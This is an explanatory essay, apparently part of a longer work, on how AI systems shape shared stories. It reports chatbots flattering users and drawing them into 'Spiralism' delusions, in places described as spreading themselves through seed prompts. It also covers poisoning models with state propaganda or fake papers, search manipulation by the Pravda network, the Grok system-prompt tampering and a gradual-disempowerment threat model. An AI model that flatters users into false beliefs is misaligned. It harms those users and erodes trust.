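Adele Lopez, a software engineer, read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had developed delusions. Most of the accounts showed something other than psychosis. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes users who announced that they had "awakened" a personality in ChatGPT, usually in the GPT-4o model. The user would introduce it on Reddit with a long manifesto, and a month or two later the AI was writing almost everything the account posted. Much of it concerned the Spiral, a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and endless growth.

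Spiralism easily passes the test of authorship because the AI wrote most of the text. Lopez thinks the main themes usually arose separately in different conversations, because users were upset to find on other people's pages what they had taken for their own insights. But users also contributed, many by starting with a "seed", a prompt that somebody had posted to bring out this kind of AI personality. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, and about half worked. A few of the personalities opposed spiralism, apparently because their users did.

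The number of followers is much less certain. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* gives Lopez's rough figure of 10,000 cases at some point in 2025, on sites including Reddit, Discord and LinkedIn. Lopez searched for people who posted in this style, so the estimate would miss anyone who kept the belief private and might include some who were only playing along.

Some followers were harmed. Their earlier interests disappeared from their accounts, and according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30% of cases progressed to a project, such as a website, a discussion forum or a manifesto. Lopez found outcomes ranging from preventing a suicide to causing one. CBS News describes a user named Small who watched the entrance of a store for a "life partner" who never came. "That was the moment that my spiral ended," she said. Her story shows that a relationship with a chatbot can cause harm, but not that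 she shared the spiralists' beliefs.

Interest in Spiralism cooled from August 2025, after a busy spring and summer, which is a short time for a faith. Lopez attributes the decline to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August, although users successfully campaigned to get it back within days. New cases still appeared afterwards. *Persona Parasitology*, a later response to Lopez, refers to the chatter about these personalities as being from "a few months back".

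Lopez calls many of the AI personalities parasites because they feed their users' false beliefs and get them to spread more such personalities. One reader objected that this leaves out the users' reasons. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious and in trouble sees posting its manifesto as a kind of humanitarian aid, and the reader argued that ignoring this is as unhelpful as describing Christians without mentioning what they believe. Lopez replied that most of these users take spiralism at least somewhat seriously, but that the AI's flattery also makes them feel important. The objection is a good one, since people can only follow a faith if they believe some of it.

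### From one conversation to a group

In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) propose a way that a private chat could become a group's belief. By philosophical vertigo they mean becoming unsure what counts as a mind and whom to trust for the truth, while feeling that everything is urgent and full of meaning. They think that both public talk about AI and long conversations with it can cause this state, and that it leaves people more open to new stories.

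Such beliefs start when a model affirms what the user says and elaborates on it. Pollak and colleagues draw on the work of the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who studies how religious groups build shared imaginary worlds and come to feel that the beings in them are real. This normally takes months of practice, partly because believers have to imagine both sides of the conversation, but a chatbot supplies the other side immediately. OpenAI has since made its models less flattering, and reports that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%.

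Next, the user posts the result. People in this state often feel driven to write, and the model can turn a page of notes into a book.

Other people then recognise the theme. A popular model gives many users similar material, so a stranger's post may closely match what a reader's own chatbot wrote the night before. The match can look like independent confirmation, even though both texts came from the same model. It can also show believers that other people have been told the same story, as the town meeting did in Norwick.

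Finally, the text can become training data for later models, and some spiralists write their manifestos for that purpose. Pollak and colleagues mention an eye disease that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later told users it was real. A little text can evidently be enough to get a false claim into chatbots' answers, but repeating a fake diagnosis to someone who asks about symptoms is very different from converting them to a faith.

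The evidence is weakest on whether believers form groups. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes *Rolling Stone* on believers "working in tandem" on Reddit and Discord. But Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, a blog post that draws on reporting by The Verge, notes that many of the accounts got little or no response. This may be because too many believers started projects of their own for each to find an audience. If there were roughly 10,000 spiralists and roughly 30% of them started a project, there would be only about two other believers for each founder.

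Pollak and colleagues find "some coordination within groups, but little emergent order". They describe three possible futures. In the first, people drift into private realities, each shared only with an AI. In the second, many small subcultures form, but none can support a wider public world. In the third, one of the new frameworks grows large enough for laws and institutions to adapt to it. Spiralism so far seems to fall between the first two.

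Their paper is mostly a set of hypotheses, with no measurements of its own. Pollak and Morrin have received grants from OpenAI to study psychological harms linked to AI, and Shanahan works for and owns shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Is a chatbot a charismatic leader?

Some scholars of religion compare chatbots to gurus. The sociologist Max Weber used the term "charismatic authority" for power that comes from followers' belief in a leader's exceptional qualities. Shipley (2026) argues in *The Guru in Your Pocket* that users can form a similar relationship with a chatbot. It answers at once, remembers what they said before and speaks confidently about questions with no objectively correct answer, such as what their suffering means. On this account, AI becomes charismatic to each user individually, whereas a human guru gathers a crowd. One example is GitaGPT, which uses AI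 avatars of the Hindu god Krishna to give personal advice from the Bhagavad Gita.

Comparing chatbots to gurus has a serious problem, because a guru leads a crowd while a chatbot talks to one person at a time. A guru's followers can see one another, so each knows that the others recognise the guru's authority, and the guru can ask them all to act on the same day. Shipley accepts that AI has no collective creed, congregation or membership. A million people who each consult a wise chatbot in private are like Upham's residents, who all stayed at home.

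It is also unclear whether the chatbot or the user is leading. The religion scholar Beth Singler points out in TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* that chatbots have learned from religious and philosophical texts, so they can write fluently in that style when a user steers them towards it. If a chatbot also goes along with users who doubt the faith, it is unlikely to hold a group of believers together for long.

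In *Charismatic machines*, Barisione (2026) accepts the word charisma but calls this kind of authority "structurally unstable". AI gains it by convincingly acting as if it understands, and people see the system as both human-like and superhuman. Weber thought human charisma was unstable too, and that it survives a leader's death only if followers turn it into offices and rules. Spiralism has no obvious equivalent of an office such as bishop.

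In Anis (2026), *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening*, the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda says that AI may help with information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality". No experiment could settle whether he is right, but the objection matters socially because religious teachers who refuse to recognise a chatbot's authority are unlikely to let it rewrite their tradition.

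Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, thinks AI has already become a religion because of the way people talk about it, not because anyone worships machines. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AI a "magical intelligence in the sky". If so, the people who run AI laboratories may fit the role of charismatic leader better than their products do.

Claims about how many people use AI for spiritual guidance also need checking. Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026), a reprint of Shipley's article, takes its data from Pew Research Center, which found that about one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is millions of people, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a divorce is not necessarily seeking spiritual guidance.

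### Asking the oracle again

AI fortune-telling in China has a more clearly defined community than spiralism, but AI wrote much less of the story behind it. In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 regular users of AI divination, observed online groups for three weeks, and collected 1,842 posts from WeChat, RedNote and Cece, a fortune-telling platform. Users ask models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek to read their palms, faces or BaZi, a chart of a person's destiny.

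The model writes each reading, but the symbols and rules come from traditions much older than computers. Chinese diviners were reading oracle bones in the Shang dynasty, more than 3,000 years ago. The study doesn't estimate how many people use AI this way, and all of its interviewees were already habitual users.

The harms also seem modest. People looking for entertainment or comfort accepted the readings most readily, while those facing major decisions were cautious and usually treated the AI as one opinion among several. But the AI tools do not refuse harmful requests that a traditional fortune-teller would turn down on ethical grounds.

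Users shared their readings, asked one another for interpretations, and often repeated a question with small changes until they got an answer they liked. This also weakens the comparison with a guru, because a prophet has very little authority over followers who can keep asking for a new prophecy until one suits them. These users share an old system of symbols and a place to discuss it, but the predictions remain personal.

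### A religion for AI agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which can plan and use software tools as well as write, opened at the end of January 2026. Humans could look but not take part. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that within four days the site had 1.5 million registered accounts, over 62,000 posts and more than 2.3 million comments. The agents seemed to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and a Church of Molt with its own website and pictures of lobsters in space.

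Sceptics questioned how much of this the agents had thought up themselves. People set agents up and give them instructions, so an owner who found a lobster religion funny could have asked for one, and readers can't tell from a post whether that happened. But such a request may not be necessary. Pollak and colleagues cite evidence that some models drift towards spiritual themes when they talk to one another without human direction. In the letter-naming game, agents also settled on a shared convention that nobody had chosen for them.

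The registration figures are a poor guide to how many agents took part, let alone how many believed anything. Even if every post came from a different account, about 96% of the accounts had posted nothing. The site also had nearly 14,000 communities, averaging four or five posts each. More importantly for large human groups, an agent's post is not evidence that any person has adopted Crustafarianism, given anything up for it or stayed with it.

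Agents do respond to stories, however. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested Harari's idea about shared narratives on copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The agents played five rounds in groups of four. Each round, every agent received ten tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the software multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Each token contributed returned 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 tokens to the agent that gave it, but everyone did better if all contributed. This is a free-rider problem, like the altered version of the ditch.

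Before the game, most agents read a short story and were told in the prompt that their mother had read it to them every night and that it influenced their behaviour. Eight of the stories were about cooperation. For comparison, other agents got a nonsense story, no story, or an instruction to maximise their own reward. The four agents in each group either all had the same prompt or each got one of the 12 prompts at random.

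| Prompt | Share of tokens contributed when all four agents had it | Average total payoff in mixed groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old man and his sons | 96% | 63.6 |
| *Odyssey* | 71% | 68.2 |
| Nonsense story ("Plumber") | 72% | 68.4 |
| No story | 55% | 73.8 |
| Maximise own reward | 48% | 90.9 |

Cooperative stories clearly raised contributions, and the ranking stayed much the same in groups of 16 and 32. But nonsense text did about as well as Homer, so a story's moral can't explain the whole effect.

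Großmann and colleagues conclude that giving agents different stories reverses the benefit and reduces collaboration. Their own payoffs suggest otherwise. If an agent's group contributes a share *s* of its tokens, the average payoff over five rounds is

50 + 25*s*.

The average payoff across all 12 prompts in the mixed groups was about 69.4, which implies an average contribution (*s*) of about 77%, compared with 78% across the 12 kinds of same-story group. Mixing the stories therefore hardly changed how much the agents gave, but it did change who profited, because everyone in a group gets an equal share of the pool and whoever keeps the most tokens always earns the most.

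We can also learn very little about people from the experiment. Telling an agent that a story influences its behaviour is more or less giving it an order, and the cooperative stories are full of words about teamwork. The agents had nothing at stake, and they weren't told what the others had read, so the stories couldn't work by becoming common knowledge. Großmann and colleagues say they don't interpret the results as evidence of human-like priming.

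### Small next to an ordinary church

Spiralism is tiny compared with a successful church. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria, claims almost 9 million members, according to Open Forum, about 900 times Lopez's estimate of 10,000 for spiralism. Both figures are uncertain, and the comparison is harsh because the church has had decades to grow. Ten thousand followers within a few months would be a fast start for any new religion, and Christianity, on Harari's account, may have started with fewer.

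Spiralism's bigger weakness is that it didn't retain or organise its followers. New religions usually have meetings, leaders and duties, which give members a reason to come back when their enthusiasm fades. Spiralists depended heavily on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and many returned to their old interests around the time the company withdrew it. People did act together in the campaign to restore the model, but they could support it because they missed the chatbot, regardless of what they thought of Spiralism.

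Many more people may share one of the beliefs behind spiralism, that AI is already conscious. Pollak and colleagues cite polls suggesting that around 10% of adults think so. People who say this publicly are often called delusional, so some believers presumably keep quiet. If so, they may greatly underestimate how many others agree with them, and a public event that revealed the real number could matter more than additional manifestos.

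Existing religions can already use private chatbot conversations to connect people with a congregation. All the major religions now have chatbots, according to Open Forum. Its writer tried one linked to the Redeemed Christian Church of God. The chatbot led the writer through a prayer for salvation, then asked for a name, email address and phone number.

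## Who controls the stories that AI systems tell?

Narrative power is the ability to decide which stories a large population encounters, and in what form. A few companies hold much of this power in AI because they train the most popular models, write the models' standing instructions and choose what the models search. Governments can influence the models by regulating those companies or buying from them. They can also do so without contacting the companies, by filling the web with text that the models learn from.

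| Point of control | Who holds it | How visible its use is | How fast it changes answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Developers, and anyone who publishes a lot of free text | Low, since most companies keep their data secret | Months or years |
| Post-training | Developers, under pressure from governments and large customers | Partial, since some publish their aims | Weeks or months |
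| System prompt | Developers, and organisations that build products on a model | Low, unless somebody publishes or leaks it | Minutes |
| Sources a model searches | Developers, search engines and publishers | Fairly high where answers include links | Hours or days |
| Default assistant | Phone makers, employers, schools and governments | High, though contracts may be secret | As fast as a software update or a new contract |

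### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages from about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

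Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material, because other sites have copied it. The documents from government and news sites made up about 0.2% of the whole collection. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) also got 0.2% for Chinese in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, though they used a different collection and counted only pages from state outlets' own sites.

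To test whether state-controlled news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

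Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model in this way, so the team compared languages. They put the same questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer came from, judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, the less free the press, the more favourable the models' answers about the government were in the local language compared with English.

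A language gap could have other causes, such as sincere patriotism among people who write in Chinese. But several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, which is harder to explain by patriotism. The studies used models that are now old, so Messing, a member of the team, repeated the main ones on current systems. The pattern remained after two years of better models and more safety work, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

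Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintentional, since the Chinese state wrote its propaganda for people. Now that governments know about the effect, they have a reason to write for models too.

Independent publishers that block the crawlers collecting AI training data may be making it easier for states to influence the stories AI systems tell. In the English web crawls that Li and colleagues examined, outlets under state editorial control supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The latest jump happened mainly because independent outlets began blocking these crawlers. The size of the overall rise depends partly on how outlets are classified. The team applied its 2025 classification, which counts Voice of America's parent agency as state-controlled, to every year. Under the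 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

All state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so their influence on English answers is probably small. Smaller languages are more exposed. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, more than half of which came from government-controlled outlets. These outlets therefore produce about a tenth of the Uyghur text available to a model, at a time when the recent history of the Uyghurs is in dispute.

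Developers can filter such text out, but this also involves a political judgment. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed Russian state propaganda, partly by using the list of domains that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. They also filtered Russian text by topic because Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as gay rights, which makes the surviving pages unreliable evidence of what Russians think. The reasoning is sound, but another government could use the same method to remove criticism of itself.

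### Two governments and the model's point of view

China directly regulates the output of AI systems. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard sets tests for compliance. Developers need a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. They also need a bank of questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so it can't pass by avoiding these subjects.

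Messing's rerun may show the difference between this kind of control and the slower influence of training data. The American models were more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable in both languages and ranked first of nine models in each. This is consistent with deliberate post-training, although DeepSeek may also have trained on more state media.

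The United States used government purchasing instead. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. The order singles out one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. To help show that they comply, vendors can disclose the system prompt. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem, it pays for the model's removal.

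AP's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compared the order with China's state-driven approach. The comparison is fair in that both governments set conditions on a model's ideology. But the Chinese rules cover every AI service offered to the public, while the American order does not restrict private sales, and no American company has to sell to the government. Companies still have a financial reason to comply. The technologist Neil Sahota told NPR reporter Allyn (2025) that companies "might have to do something" if hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts were at stake. He also asked whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counts as political.

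In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies what to request from AI vendors. Every vendor has to supply a usage policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask about system prompts, the vendor's own tests for bias, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

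The wording kept changing in 2026 as the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft named DEI as an example of forbidden dogma but asked contractors only for "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft removed the mention of DEI and required contractors to ensure compliance.

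Companies objected, and the final clause is milder. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually and drops the ban on building in ideological judgments. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October. A day later, the Pentagon issued its own contract templates based on the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials must comply with them.

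A vendor could meet all these requirements with a special system prompt for federal customers and leave the public version unchanged. It could also change the model for everyone, because one version is cheaper to maintain. The public could not tell from the contracts which the vendor had done.

### What the developers say they want

Two of the largest developers have published documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with very different politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and keep its own opinions to itself. Anthropic reasons that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

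The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. People who wanted to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could remove the need for that cooperation. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells models to take an objective point of view by default and not to pursue their own agenda. It also rules out using them to manipulate people at scale or undermine their autonomy.

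These documents are useful because outsiders can use them to hold the companies to account. But the companies wrote the rules, interpret them and can revise them. A published aim is also only weak evidence of what a model does.

Independent measurements suggest that American readers do not see the models as neutral. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats saw this too, though less strongly than Republicans. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant readers perceived.

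The study measures how biased answers look to readers, which can differ from how biased they are. If one party disputes a fact, an accurate answer will seem to favour the other. Perceived slant still matters for a shared narrative, because people are unlikely to accept one from a source they think belongs to the other side.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change what a model writes. The best-documented failures involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

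Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) mentions a baseball podcast that had asked only about a player's statistics. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Musk had previously accused South African leaders of promoting the genocide of white people. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

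xAI promised to publish its prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. On 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, an update brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler". xAI tested the prompt line by line to find the cause, and Willison (2025) quotes its findings. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply to posts "just like a human".

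Neither line mentions Hitler. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, on why a model can still produce such output. Hall says models don't precisely understand their prompts and keep predicting the next word from what they learned in training. The people who control the prompt can therefore change a model's output within minutes, but they can't predict the result.

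xAI published Grok's prompts in May, which made Grok easier to check but didn't prevent the failure in July. The May and July episodes both ended quickly because the output was grotesque and anyone on X could see it. An instruction to write slightly warmer accounts of one party's founders would be much harder to spot. Each answer might look reasonable, and only somebody who compared thousands of answers from before and after the change would notice.

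### What a chatbot finds when it searches

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a new page can affect an answer without any retraining. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, may be designed to influence answers this way. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, had warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

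In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false stories in 33% of their answers. A month later, Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate, which they reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, several times each, in Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 treated the claim with some caution, but a third of the answers that didn't endorse it presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

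The choice of questions doesn't seem to explain the gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and only 14 of the 160 answers to them (9%) cited Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The academic audit is easier to check, but it covers a single day and a very small set of questions.

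Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the Pravda links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that successful manipulation would show up in answers to all kinds of questions. I don't find this convincing, because a sensible propagandist would choose subjects that reliable sources have neglected. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids. The low rates are good news, but they don't show that data voids and manipulation are separate problems.

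Ordinary state media may influence AI systems more than disguised websites do. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media to consult, and the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments mostly write for foreigners.

An owner can also build the reference work. Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that much of it closely follows Wikipedia, but that articles about elected officials and controversial subjects had changed more than others. Grokipedia also cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of links to sites such as Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

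*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which both encyclopedias mostly framed topics in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. This difference is smaller than the publicity on either side suggests, and the study used Grokipedia's first version, which has since changed. Who decides on the content may matter more. Wikipedia's volunteers argue about a country's history on public pages. Grokipedia's readers can request changes, but Grok reviews the requests, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) points out, and Musk's company controls Grok.

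### Who chooses the assistant?

These controls have little effect on people who use a different assistant. Many people use whichever assistant comes with their phone, search engine or office software, so the companies that set these defaults decide which model's stories they encounter.

ChatGPT still dominates, but less than it did. Its share of visits to AI chatbot websites fell from roughly 87% in January 2025 to roughly 65% a year later, according to the traffic-analysis company Similarweb, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to about 22%. The chance that two randomly chosen visits went to the same assistant is the sum of the squared shares. Ignoring the smaller companies, it fell from

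0.87² + 0.06² = 76% to 0.65² + 0.22² = 47%.

A resident of Upham guessing what the neighbours had read about the sea wall would therefore have been right about three-quarters of the time at the start of 2025 and about half the time a year later. These figures exclude apps and assistants built into other products, where defaults have the most influence.

Governments also choose AI assistants for their own staff. Early in 2026, the president and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it objected to a demand that the government be free to use its models for any lawful purpose. The GSA then removed the company from its contract programmes, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The dispute shows that a large customer can withdraw a model from many employees at once, although it was about how the models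 could be used and had little to do with slant.

### Could culture stop depending on people?

So far, somebody has held each control, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which nobody does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through a long series of small, individually sensible decisions, without any AI system turning hostile.

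Stories have always needed people to invent them, pass them on and act on them. This has kept culture roughly compatible with human life, because a faith that ruined all its followers would die out. As AI systems write more of the stories, choose which ones to show and keep people company, the stories that spread could increasingly be those that suit the systems. Stories could also change faster than people can learn which ones are harmful. Losses in one area would make losses in others worse. For example, people whose work the economy no longer needs have less money to support the culture they want and less power to make a government protect it.

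Some of the early steps are visible, such as the spiralists' manifestos and agents' posts to one another on Moltbook. But a story read only by machines has no effect on Ana and Ben's ditch as long as they dig it themselves. Culture would stop depending on people only if AI also took over most of the joint action that stories support, such as running companies, collecting fines and fighting wars. The cultural part of the argument therefore depends on the economic part, without which the threat is small.

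*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while human influence gradually declines. That assumption needs defending, because AI development relies on chip factories, power grids, investors and courts, which a society with failing institutions might not be able to sustain. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those institutions might still work very well without serving people.

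This argument is hard to test because it predicts no particular event. One sign of it would be an institution that kept telling a story after its members had stopped wanting it, because the AI systems that wrote and distributed the story no longer depended on the members' approval.

### Rival models and rival camps

Competition is the usual check on a company that controls the stories an AI system tells. Anyone who distrusts Grok can use Claude, and a newspaper can test both. This limits what an owner can get away with, but it has produced less variety than one might hope. Rival companies' models write similar plots, and American readers see most of them as leaning the same way politically. Even Grokipedia took much of its text from Wikipedia, which it was meant to replace.

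Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a different protection. A school that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that someone at the company will rewrite the prompt. The copy still carries whatever slant its developer trained into it, and anyone can change that slant with a fairly small amount of text. Training on 6,400 articles made Llama friendlier to the Chinese government, and a ministry, a church or a group of exiles could collect far more than that.

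User choice could make things worse where the models do differ. If people pick the assistant that agrees with them, each political camp may end up with its own account of the past. Suppose half of Norwick uses one assistant and half uses another, and the two give conflicting histories of the sea wall. With 500 people each, neither half can supply the 600 volunteers. But a boycott of the other half's shops needs far fewer people, and each half has a shared story to organise it around. Grokipedia fits this pattern, since it differs from Wikipedia most on politicians and controversies, while much of the rest is unchanged.

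Public exposure works best when the people who could object see the same output. Everyone on X could read what Grok wrote in July 2025. But people who ask a chatbot about Xi Jinping in Chinese seldom compare answers with people who ask in English, so the same company can give the two groups different accounts for years without either group noticing.

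## Can AI help groups reach agreement without steering them?

AI can help small groups agree on a written statement, and in British experiments the groups also became less divided. Testing whether the AI steers them is harder. An AI mediator can select wording by predicting how people will react, much as a persuasive chatbot does, so whether it steers the group depends largely on the rules around the model.

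### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In their experiments, groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

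1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. Software counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several winning statements.
5. The group members rank those statements themselves, and the top one goes back to everyone.
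6. Each person privately criticises it. The models use the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group votes again.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. Suppose draft A lowers the voting age for all elections, B lowers it only for local ones, and C leaves it unchanged. Two people rank them A-B-C, two rank them C-B-A, and one ranks them B-A-C. B beats A and C by three votes to two each, so it wins, although only one person ranked it first.

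The study by Tessler and colleagues had 5,734 participants in the UK. To compare the AI with human mediators, they set up 75 groups and trained one person in each to mediate, promising a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over non-professional mediators, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds rather than minutes.

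The groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to roughly one more person joining the majority for every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

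Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Those groups also skipped the round of criticism, so the comparison is imperfect. But opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that having a single text to agree on may matter more than having an AI write it.

### Did the machine push anyone?

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population. Many separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

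These shifts could have come from good deliberation or from a biased mediator. To find out which, the researchers checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards a position also moved further towards it, and found no significant link. This is reassuring, but because the test compares groups, it could miss a slant that was equally strong in all of them.

The follow-up work contains more proposals and criticism than results. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when real political decisions were at stake. Someone who understood the system might exaggerate their opinion to pull the statement towards their side.

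### First-person stories from residents' comments

A US school district with about 50,000 students used AI in a real and bitter dispute over a proposal for its first major change to school zones in over 30 years. The district had collected thousands of comments. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned 2,480 of them into short stories for the public to read. Each story told several people's experiences through one first-person narrator and linked to the original comments. The AI wrote 190 stories, and human reviewers dropped 66 and edited 44.

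The team then tested different kinds of story on 198 American parents from outside the project. Stories based on experiences scored 3.72 out of 5 for respect towards the people behind them, compared with 3.29 for stories based on opinions. For trust, the scores were 3.64 and 3.26. The type of story did not significantly affect whether parents changed their minds about diversity in schools.

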